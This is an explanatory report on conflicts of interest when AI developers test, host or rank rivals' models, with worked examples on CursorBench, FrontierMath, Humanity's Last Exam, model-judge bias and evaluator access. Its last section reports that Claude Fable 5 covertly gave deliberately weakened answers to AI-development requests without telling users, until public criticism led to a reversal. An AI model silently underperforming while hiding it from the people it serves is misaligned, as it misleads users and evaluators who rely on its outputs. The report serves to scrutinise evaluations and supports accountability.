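# Conflicts of interest when an AI company evaluates its rivals' models

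## What the conflict is and which companies have it

AI developers do much of the testing of one another's models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others write tests, run competitors' models on them and publish the scores, which customers and investors use to compare suppliers. Some developers are also hosts, which serve other developers' models to customers through a cloud or inside a product. A developer that also hosts, evaluates, grades or ranks competing models has a dual role, and it is an interested evaluator if it gains or loses commercially from the result.

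SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, builds AI models, sells a rival's models and publishes test scores. It absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. On August 14 it completed its purchase of Cursor, a code editor whose users can choose among models from several developers (Cursor, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that SpaceX had just renamed the editor Grok Build and that it offers OpenAI's entire GPT-6 family. Cursor's website had a page of evaluations in the same menu as the company's own models, Grok and Composer.

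### Conflict of interest as a situation

Professional ethics uses the phrase "conflict of interest" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it comes close to an accusation. Most later accounts go back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), written for doctors and medical researchers, defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional's judgement is meant to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional wants, such as money.

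In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on this and changed the emphasis from tendency to risk. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. Finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, and the person in it may be entirely honest. The committee also disliked the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because it suggests that there is no real problem until someone acts on the secondary interest. By then, the committee argued, the problem has become a different offence, such as scientific misconduct.

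In an AI evaluation, the primary interest is an accurate comparison that other people can rely on. The secondary interests include sales, market share and the value of a shareholding, all of which are legitimate. *Subconscious value influences on science* criticizes Thompson and others for leaving unclear whether an "interest" is what somebody wants or what is worth wanting, but concludes that in practice only what somebody wants matters. A company that wants to sell its model therefore has an interest in this sense, however good the model is.

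People with a conflict of interest often cite their record in their defense. The committee replied that outsiders can seldom establish motives, especially an institution's, and that a conflict can influence people without their noticing. A better defense is that the result should be judged without regard to the finances of whoever produced it. The committee replied that many of the people who depend on a result cannot check it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

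That second reply is weaker for AI than for medicine, because clinical trials are hard to repeat, while an outsider with the tasks, the prompts and access to the models can rerun many AI tests for little more than the cost of computing. If a company publishes enough for that, readers can largely judge its result without having to trust the company. They can't do so if it keeps the tasks or settings private, and are then in the same position as the patient.

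### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

A company that tests its own model has an obvious interest in a favorable score, so readers know roughly how to discount it.

An evaluator that takes money from the company it evaluates has a client-pays conflict, even if it sells no model of its own. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes Scale AI, which sells training data to model developers and also runs public rankings called SEAL. The paper reproduces a page on which Scale lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it ranks both companies' models. A firm in that position has a reason to design tests that favor its clients' strengths. Bansal and Maini base their argument on this incentive and say they do not see the effect in the SEAL rankings.

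An AI company that tests a competitor's model has a conflict of interest because it has a model of its own to sell. Usually neither company pays the other, and the competitor may not even know about the test. Remedies for conflicts in which a client pays its evaluator, such as having someone else pay or making the evaluator disclose its clients, therefore don't remove this one. The evaluator's interest is also harder to determine than that of a company testing itself, because the competitor may itself be a supplier, a tenant or a company the evaluator partly owns.

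A company can combine these arrangements. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought about 49% of Scale AI. Scale's rankings still have the old conflict, because they cover companies that pay Scale as clients, and they now have a second one because a large part-owner competes with the companies being ranked.

### What an evaluation consists of

Most evaluations center on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known early benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exams, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A benchmark's maintainer is the person or organization that writes, changes, runs and retires it.

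Testing a model on a benchmark requires a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings through which the model runs. For a multiple-choice test, the harness can be a few lines of code. For a programming task, it may let the model open files, run its program, read the error messages and try again, and a good part of the score then depends on the harness. Some harnesses are commercial products. Semafor expected xAI to turn Cursor into one that would compete with OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity, and to gain efficiency and capability by developing Grok alongside it. If that happens, the score of Anthropic's Claude in Cursor will partly measure how well Claude fits a tool whose owner shaped it around Grok.

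A program can grade multiple-choice answers, but someone or something has to read an essay or a piece of medical advice to grade it. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Both human and model graders have preferences. Bansal and Maini tried to measure what happens when a grader's preferences have also shaped the training of a model it grades. They imagined two data firms, each of which sells training answers to one client and then judges both clients' models. OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for the experts at one firm and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those at the other, and each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. They then gave both copies 805 new queries and had GPT-4o and Claude each pick the better response to every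 query.

| Judge | Picked the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Picked the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

So the winner changes with the judge. Bansal and Maini also give each judge a "self-bias" score, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but the data don't support separate scores. Both come from the same gap of 93 votes (407 minus 314, and 489 minus 396), because every vote that one copy gains the other loses. If the two copies were equal in quality, nearly all the bias was Claude's, whereas if Claude's split was fair, all of it was GPT-4o's. Without a neutral third judge, nobody can tell how much of the bias came from each. The result still matters to anyone reading a comparison, because the experiment involved no bad faith or leaked questions.

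Chatbot Arena, one of the most popular leaderboards for ranking models, lets visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, in which a model that leads by *d* points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the time. In the experiment above, GPT-4o's votes put the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 7 points ahead, or about 51 wins in every 100. Claude's votes put the other copy 81 points ahead, or about 61 wins in every 100. Bansal and Maini point out that developers have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points.

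The last term is contamination, which means that test material, or something close to it, was in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train on large parts of the internet, and many benchmarks come from there too. Bansal and Maini cite several studies in which models that did well on GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, did markedly worse once researchers altered the problems slightly. A private benchmark, whose maintainer keeps the questions secret, partly solves the problem. But everyone else must then trust the maintainer, which is harder when the maintainer also trains models.

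### Who holds which role

Judging any such comparison starts with listing what else the evaluator does. The table below does this for seven companies as of late 2026. "Evaluates" means the company has itself run rivals' models on a test; copying a rival's published score into a launch announcement does not count. The grading column gives one example of who or what decided the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so shares in either count as shares in an evaluator. A dash means there is no well-known case, though one may exist.

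FACTS Grounding is Google's test of whether an answer keeps to a given document, and Kaggle is a Google site that hosts benchmarks and competitions. Microsoft's SDBench tests models on diagnosing medical cases, and PyRIT is its software for probing models for weaknesses. Amazon's SWE-PolyBench tests models on repairing code. Amazon also sells access to models through Bedrock, which includes tools for comparing them. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and Promptfoo is a testing tool that OpenAI bought in 2026. Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one model probes another for bad behaviour, and a test of political even-handedness. Meta's Gaia2 tests models on errands in a simulated environment called ARE. CursorBench is Cursor's coding test.

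| Company | Develops | Hosts rivals' models | Evaluates rivals | Grades rivals with | Maintains a benchmark | Built or owns a testing tool | Holds shares in an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Claude | yes | Gemini and rivals' models | FACTS Grounding | Kaggle | Anthropic (13.4%) |
| Microsoft | MAI | GPT, Claude | yes | a model judge | SDBench | PyRIT | OpenAI, Anthropic |
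| Amazon | Nova | Claude | yes | automated code tests | SWE-PolyBench | Bedrock's evaluation tools | Anthropic (14.6%) |
| OpenAI | GPT | – | yes | a GPT model | HealthBench | Promptfoo | – |
| Anthropic | Claude | – | yes | Claude | even-handedness test | Petri | – |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | – | yes | a Llama model | Gaia2 | ARE | Scale AI (about 49%) |
| SpaceX | Grok, Composer | GPT-6 family | yes | Cursor's own scoring | CursorBench | Grok Build, as a harness | – |

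Scale AI is in Meta's row because it publishes the SEAL rankings and co-wrote Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions.

All seven companies develop models and have evaluated competitors' models, so none of them is disinterested, but some are more entangled with their rivals than others. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they test but do not resell those companies' models. The three big cloud companies have an entry in every column of the table. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) examines the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, in which Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic said the resulting conflicts were hard to foresee fully or to mitigate.

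The Institute of Medicine's committee treated a conflict's severity as a matter of degree that depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. A full row in the table therefore doesn't show how severe a company's conflict is. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person judging has more discretion. Lichtenberg values Amazon's holding in Anthropic at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion at the offer price. Both relationships are also long, since Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

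Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, which limits what the two companies can make Anthropic do. The shares belong to a class held mainly by strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google still benefit if Anthropic succeeds, so each has a conflict of interest when it publishes a comparison of models.

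Discretion is probably the most relevant of the committee's criteria for AI. The committee's example was the lead investigator of a clinical trial, who makes many small, often hidden decisions about which patients to admit, what counts as an outcome and which statistics to run. An AI evaluator makes as many decisions about prompts, time limits and repeated attempts, usually without the independent board that oversees a drug trial. The committee considered the possible harm more serious when accountability is weak and when more decisions depend on the result. By the second measure, the possible harm is more serious for a leaderboard that thousands of buyers consult than for a test a company runs to choose its own supplier.

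### Which way the bias can run

A company that evaluates its rivals' models may favour its own, and SpaceX has a motive to do so. When a Cursor customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that developer gets paid for the computing. Semafor noted that when the customer picks Grok or one of Cursor's own models, SpaceX may keep both the subscription and the revenue from the model. Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* cites a Bloomberg report that Musk told employees in August that the company "must succeed on the software front".

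A company can also have reason to favour a rival. Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock and keeps a fee, and Fortune (2026) reported that it booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026. According to Lichtenberg, sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, up from 11% in 2023. Microsoft has a similar interest in OpenAI. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of the company's revenue. Microsoft also has its own MAI models, so a test that flattered either those or OpenAI's would help part of its business. Outsiders cannot tell from the accounts which interest will matter more to the people running the test.

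A company also has a conflict of interest when it evaluates a rival it has reason to fear or distrust. On August 28, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the editor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. The two sides reached a new agreement on December 2. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), it will also bring OpenAI's Astra models to more developers and businesses. If either company had published a test of the other's models that autumn, it would have had a motive to find fault. SpaceX would also have had a motive to judge the GPT models leniently, because losing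 them would make Cursor less appealing.

SpaceX has financial reasons to want Claude to do badly and to want it to do well. Its model Grok competes with Claude, but Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus data centre, so SpaceX earns something when customers prefer Claude. Knowing that an evaluator has a stake is therefore not enough to correct its scores. A reader also needs evidence about the particular test to judge the size and direction of any bias.

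That evidence comes from five stages of the work: choosing the test, getting access to the models, running them, grading the answers and publishing the results. Suppose Amazon compared its Nova models with Claude. It would choose the tasks, perhaps already knowing which ones Nova does well. It would need access to Claude, and the version it got might differ from the one Anthropic's direct customers use. It would run both models in a harness, with settings that might suit one better than the other. It would choose a person, a program or a model to grade the answers. It would then decide which results to publish, and in how much detail.

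## Checking who wrote the test and who has seen it

A company that writes a benchmark can gain from it without leaking a question or altering a score. It can pick tasks that suit its own model. It also knows the tasks in advance and may train the model on data from the same source. The company then decides when to release a new version of the test and when to retire it. Competitors often learn of these decisions only when the scores appear.

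CursorBench, the coding test that SpaceX acquired along with Cursor, has raised most of these problems in less than a year.

### How Cursor builds its test

Cursor used CursorBench internally to improve its product before first describing it publicly in March 2026. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the tasks come from a tool called Cursor Blame, which traces finished code back to the request behind it. When one of Cursor's engineers asks the editor's AI agent for a change and adds the resulting code to the company's codebase, Cursor has a realistic request and a solution that an engineer accepted.

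Cursor has good reasons to build its test this way. Many coding benchmarks state the problem clearly, while working programmers often type a line or two and expect the model to work out the rest. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a Cursor employee named Schmidt, whose team tests new models, says the model has to infer what the user wants, find the root cause, fix it and check the fix. Cursor also keeps the tasks private, which limits contamination.

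Outsiders therefore can't rerun the test, and Digital Applied (2026) pointed out in May that Cursor had not disclosed even the number of tasks. The research institute Epoch AI lists CursorBench scores on its website, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so the listing doesn't independently confirm them.

The tasks also reflect one company's code and habits, and Cursor can train models on very similar material. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which record how people and AI agents work on code in the editor. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably learn from their own coding products, but they don't have Cursor's records.

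### How Cursor's own models have done on it

In early July 2026, Cursor ranked its own Composer 2.5 ninth on version 3.1 of the test, with 63.2%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was first with 72.9%. The leaderboard lists most models several times, once for each level of effort, so only four models were ahead of Composer: Fable 5, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Composer cost far less, at $0.55 a task against $18.02 for Fable 5 at its highest setting. Cursor prints the cost next to the score. Buyers need that figure, and it was also the one on which Cursor's model looked best.

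Version 3.2 came out later that month, with new tasks on following instructions and using tools. Composer 2.5's score fell 7.1 points to 56.1%, the largest drop of any model on both lists at the same setting. Fable 5 lost 2.4 points at its highest setting. Composer's drop is weak evidence that Cursor had tuned it to the old tasks. Tuning would produce such a drop, but GPT-5.5 lost 5.9 points at its highest setting, and OpenAI had no inside knowledge of the tasks. Cursor also published the revision even though its own model lost the most.

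Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX trained together, was a more serious case. They released it on July 8, after agreeing on the purchase but before completing it. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the announcement that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. The model had an advantage because the tasks come from work on that codebase. Depending on the snapshot's date, it may have seen only the surrounding code or also some of the accepted solutions. Cursor said that the exact impact was unclear and that it had removed the data for future models.

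Cursor left Grok 4.5's CursorBench scores out of the launch announcement, citing the snapshot and a coming update, but published them elsewhere. By late July its leaderboard showed the model at three levels of effort, the best of them in seventh place with 66.7%, each with an asterisk and a warning about the snapshot. A Cursor product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, also names CursorBench in the caption to its chart of results. Handy AI's *Model Drop* says that Cursor struck the scores from the launch entirely and quietly retired the test. The first claim is true only of the announcement, and the second is false, since the test has had further versions.

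Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the problem, which an outsider would probably never have found. But readers can't tell from an asterisk how many points to subtract. Cursor could have rescored Grok 4.5 and its rivals on only the tasks that arose after the snapshot, and published both sets of scores. Any benchmark maintainer that knows the date of a leak can do this.

Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. i-SCOOP's *Grok 4.6 agents are built for work that takes hours* gives the model's launch score on version 3.2 as 69.9%, just behind Fable 5 at 70.5%. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14. On August 21, Musk announced that Grok 4.6 had taken first place at its "extra high" setting. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) gives that score as 70.8%, a lead of 0.3 points. Cursor warns on its leaderboard that differences this small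 may mean nothing.

It is also unclear whether removing the snapshot fully solved the problem. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that the company used Grok 4.5 to generate worked examples, including some in software engineering, to train Grok 4.6. Cursor filtered out examples it judged problematic, but some of what Grok 4.5 had learned from the snapshot could still have reached Grok 4.6 through the remaining examples. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

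When SpaceX celebrated first place, Cursor had already said, in July, that it was preparing a larger update to the test. Version 4.0, with longer tasks, was out by early November. Cursor put Grok 4.6 at 41.4%, 5.2 points behind Anthropic's Opus 5, which it had led by 0.8 points on the old version. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came first with 57.8%. The newer Grok 4.7 came twentieth with 46.3%, and every entry above it was from another developer. The list included no GPT-6 models, at a time when OpenAI was planning to stop supplying Cursor.

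The owner of a test knows in advance what the next version will reward. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* says that the developers weighted the model's training toward problems that take many hours, and the test also moved toward such problems. This isn't necessarily improper, since every developer is trying to make models work for longer, and it didn't bring Grok 4.7 near the top. But a maintainer can easily remove the doubt by telling all developers about a new version at the same time, or by making sure its own training staff know no more about it than its rivals do.

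### Who wrote Humanity's Last Exam

CursorBench's owner also wrote it, but a test's owner and its author aren't always the same. Scale AI, now partly owned by Meta, co-wrote Humanity's Last Exam, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, ran Scale when the exam came out. In April 2026 Meta advertised a score of 58% on it for Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new division. An obvious objection is that Meta was boasting about a result on its own exam.

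Scale organized the exam with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Nearly a thousand academics and other specialists wrote the questions, competing for a prize fund of $500,000. The two organizations published the exam in January 2025, five months before Meta bought into Scale, so Meta had no say in the questions. But Meta now has a large stake in a company that publishes a ranking of the results and helps to look after the exam, including some questions that the organizers have kept private. The right question about Meta's score is who at Meta or Scale could see the private questions after June 2025.

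xAI, like Meta, has a connection to the exam. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has advised both Scale and xAI, taking a salary of one dollar from each. Hendrycks has said that the idea for the exam came out of a conversation with Musk, who thought the existing tests were too easy. A critic who distrusts Meta's result because of Scale should examine Grok's result just as closely.

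How the organizers selected questions probably affected the first rankings more than any of these relationships did. They tried each proposed question on leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and rejected it if the models could answer it. This made the exam hard, but it was hardest for the models used in the filter, because the organizers had removed the questions those models could answer. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released too late to be used in the filter, narrowly beat all of them when the exam appeared. R1 may simply have been good, but the filter gave it an advantage unrelated to ability. The effect should fade as developers replace the models used in the filter, although a newer model may share some of its predecessor's weaknesses.

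Like Scale, the data vendor Mercor ranks its own customers. It hires professionals to write training material for AI developers, and it also maintains APEX-Agents, a test of office work. i-SCOOP reports that Fable 5 scored 59.2% on the test and Grok 4.6 scored 57.5%. If the same lawyers and bankers write both the training tasks and the test tasks, a developer that buys the training tasks gets practice for the test, even if the vendor never sells a test question. A reader should want to know which of the ranked companies bought similar data, and whether the people who wrote the test also wrote that data.

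Keeping the questions private doesn't entirely protect such a test, because running a model through its developer's servers shows the developer the questions. When Scale launched its SEAL rankings in 2024, it dealt with this by featuring a model only if the model's developer hadn't seen the questions before. The rule is sensible, but it uses up a set of questions quickly.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

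Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the statements and solutions of most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

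OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But a developer can benefit from problems without training on them, by using them to choose between two versions of a model or to learn which areas of mathematics need work. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. But readers couldn't tell how much each possible cause contributed to the gap.

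Epoch has since made the arrangement much easier to check. It disclosed OpenAI's role when it added Tier 4, a harder set of 48 research-level problems. OpenAI has 28 of the problems and their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20. If access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved 5 of those 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld problems (50%).

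The numbers are small, and the withheld problems may happen to be easier, but the difference is the opposite of what a critic would predict. Withholding problems from a sponsor that has a stake in the results is among the easiest safeguards for a benchmark to adopt. It works best if the maintainer divides the problems at random, so that neither half is easier. The sponsor also must not learn the withheld problems later, including through its own server logs.

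### When the owner drops a test

For a long time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether a model could repair real software. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere wrote the original SWE-bench, and in 2024 OpenAI worked with them to select 500 tasks that human programmers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same.

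OpenAI gave two reasons. First, it had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and according to Digital Applied, 59.4% of them had flawed test cases, such as ones that rejected a correct repair. Second, it found that leading models, including its own, Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks in training.

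Arithmetic supports the first reason. 59.4% of 138 tasks is 82, or 16.4% of the 500 in the test. If no correct program could pass any of the 82, a model that had not memorized the original repairs could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was then 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure improvement. Some models may have passed flawed tasks by reproducing repairs they had memorized, which would make the ranking at the top even less informative.

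The decision also suited OpenAI. The 80.9% belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI on which it had claimed the top score two months before. The test was probably worn out, and OpenAI probably lost little by saying so. Readers can judge a retirement like this one by checking whether the defects affect all the developers' models, whether the test's owner has published enough for others to confirm them, and whether the owner complained about the same defects when its own model was winning. OpenAI does well on the first point, since it reported contamination in its own model too. To avoid suspicion, a company can state in advance when it will drop a test, for instance once the best model passes 80%.

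### When a rival wins

Companies often publish results in which a rival beats them on their own test. OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do professional tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in 44 occupations compared each model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 38.8% of the time. More than a year later, Cursor reported GDPval ratings of 1,735 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 1,542 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the Elo scale, that gap means Fable 5.1 would win about three comparisons in four.

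Google DeepMind had a similar experience with Humanity's First Exam in November 2026, when a rival's model led with 92.4%. CursorBench 4.0 is another such case.

Such results are good evidence against the crudest form of bias, in which a company keeps adjusting a test until its own model comes first. They also show that some companies will publish embarrassing results. But the test may still be biased. A model that loses by nine points on its own company's test might lose by fifteen on a fairer one. Losing can even help the company, because customers then trust the test more when its next model wins. To estimate the bias, a reader has to compare the result with one from another source.

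### Calculating the home advantage

Home advantage is the extra margin that a company's model has on a test the company controls:

**home advantage = (own score − rival's score, on the owned test) − (own score − rival's score, on an outside test)**

The outside test should measure the same kind of work, and neither company should control it. Subtracting the gap on one test from the gap on the other removes the general difference in ability between the two models. If Grok is simply worse than Fable at programming, it should trail on both tests, so only the change in the gap counts.

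Terminal-Bench, a test of work through a computer's command line, is one candidate for comparison with CursorBench. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok 4.5 scored 17.8% and Fable 5 scored 33.8%, a gap of 16.0 points. On CursorBench 3.2, they scored 66.7% and 70.5%, a gap of 3.8 points. Grok 4.5 therefore trailed by 12.2 points less on Cursor's test, and this difference is the home advantage.

The table repeats the calculation for later models and adds a second outside test, DeepSWE, which covers software engineering. The first three rows use CursorBench 3.2 and Terminal-Bench 3.0, and the last two use version 4.0 of each. The scores come from Cursor, Terminal-Bench, i-SCOOP and Handy AI. In two rows, neither model belongs to Cursor or SpaceX.

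| Comparison | Lead on CursorBench | Lead on DeepSWE | Lead on Terminal-Bench | Home advantage against DeepSWE | Home advantage against Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 over Fable 5 | −3.8 | −17.0 | −16.0 | +13.2 | +12.2 |
| Grok 4.6 over Fable 5 | −0.6 | −4.1 | −7.8 | +3.5 | +7.2 |
| Fable 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.3 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| Grok 4.7 over Fable 5.1 | −5.5 | +1.0 | −20.3 | −6.5 | +14.8 |
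| Fable 5.1 over GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.1 | −2.7 | +20.6 | +12.8 | −10.5 |

The rows without a Grok model serve as a control. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI controls CursorBench, so neither can have a home advantage there, but the formula still gives Fable 5 an advantage of 4 to 6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol. Results on these tests therefore differ by roughly that much even without a conflict of interest. Grok 4.5 stands out at 12 to 13 points, as one would expect of a model that had trained on Cursor's codebase, while Grok 4.6 does not stand out. The method fails for Grok 4.7 because even the sign of the result depends on which outside test is used, and the control results vary just as widely.

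Anyone can obtain a large or small home advantage by choosing the comparison after seeing the scores. An evaluator should therefore name its outside tests and rival models beforehand, use several of each, and run at least one placebo pair. It should also use the same settings for every model where it can. Terminal-Bench ran Fable 5 in Anthropic's own coding tool and Grok 4.5 in Cursor's, so part of the 12.2 points may come from the difference in tools.

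Sampling error is also large. A score of *p* on *n* separate tasks has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, which gives standard errors of 5.5 points for Fable 5 and 4.4 for Grok 4.5. Cursor doesn't disclose how many tasks its test has, but with 200 tasks the errors would be 3.2 and 3.3 points. If the four errors are independent, combining them gives the home advantage a standard error of 8.5 points. Its 95% range runs from about −4 to +29, which includes zero.

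This estimate is too pessimistic, because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. If their results on each task have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 6.0 points and the range becomes roughly 0 to 24. A company that publishes the result for each task lets readers calculate the correlation instead of guessing it. Running each task several times also reduces the error, but it can't make up for having few tasks. By the same arithmetic, it would have taken about 177,000 tasks to show that Grok 4.6's lead of 0.3 points in August was clearly different from zero, or half that many with a correlation of 0.5.

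A developer's advantage on its own test may reflect a real difference in quality. A developer that has seen how millions of people use its editor should be able to train a model that understands their short, vague requests better than a rival's does, and a test built from such requests should show this. Customers who work in that editor would get a better product. The score misleads only those who take it as a measure of programming ability in general.

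New tasks can help show whether a model's advantage comes from this kind of specialization or from inside knowledge. Suppose Cursor finished training a model and then collected requests, with permission, from engineers at other companies. If the model kept its advantage on those tasks, the skill would be real and useful to customers. An advantage that remained only on tasks from Cursor's own codebase would more likely come from the model's earlier exposure to that code.

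## Checking what access the evaluator had

A company testing its own model can use unreleased versions, read the model's private reasoning and switch off the filters. When it tests a rival's model, it is usually just a customer. The rival decides what customers can see, writes the terms they accept and can close their accounts.

Unequal access can bias a comparison even if the evaluator runs both models the same way. It mostly hurts the rival on tests of ability, because the evaluator may get a weakened version or run into refusals. But it can help the rival on safety tests. If a company tests its own model without filters and the rival's model with them, the rival's model will look safer than it is.

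### Levels of access

Most outside testing uses an API, which lets a program send requests to a model. Evaluators can have less access than that, or much more.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Type questions into the app | What ordinary users get | Which model answered, and under what instructions |
| API | Send thousands of requests to a named model | Scores, costs, speed and refusals | Whether the model refused or a separate filter did |
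| API with relaxed safeguards | Make forbidden requests with some filters off | What the model would do for someone who got past the filters | How it arrived at the answer |
| Reasoning traces | Read the working that a model writes before its answer | Lucky guesses, shortcuts, signs that the model recognized a test | Any reasoning the model did not write down |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) | Run, inspect and retrain the model on its own machines | Abilities that training had suppressed, and what happens inside the model | The training data, and the filters around the commercial product |

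The public product is a poor basis for comparing models because the developer can change what runs behind it. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, noted that the upcoming GPT-5 upgrade to ChatGPT would choose a model to suit each query. A score from such a product reflects a mix of models that varies with the questions asked.

Ordinary API access is enough for most tests of ability, but finding out how dangerous a model could be requires the developer's cooperation. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards for each other's tests in 2025. Evaluators also usually need cooperation to see reasoning traces, since many developers show customers only a summary.

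Access to a model's weights gives an evaluator the most freedom. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then test the model without sending the questions to its developer. The developer also can't withdraw access later. Companies that keep their weights secret won't normally give them to a competitor, although a secure enclave (a sealed computing environment) might let the competitor test a model without copying it.

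### When customers get a weakened model

Even when an API names a model, it may not be serving the version the developer tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and the development of frontier AI models. When a request triggered the cybersecurity or biology safeguards, a weaker model took over and the user was notified. When a request triggered the AI development safeguards, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards.

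Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's reason for the restriction, that Claude might speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may lack matching safeguards. Critics objected to the secrecy, and some to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic still let itself use the model for frontier research.

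Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), flagged requests would go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and the API would give a reason for any refusal. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because visible ones take longer to build, since users can probe them for weaknesses.

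A rival that tested Fable 5 on AI research before the change could have unknowingly published a score that was too low. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A model working as an agent may make 100 requests in a single task, so if flags fell at random, about 3% of such tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.9997^100). In practice they would cluster in tasks about AI development, so they might barely affect the score on a general test but could make the score on a test of AI research much too low.

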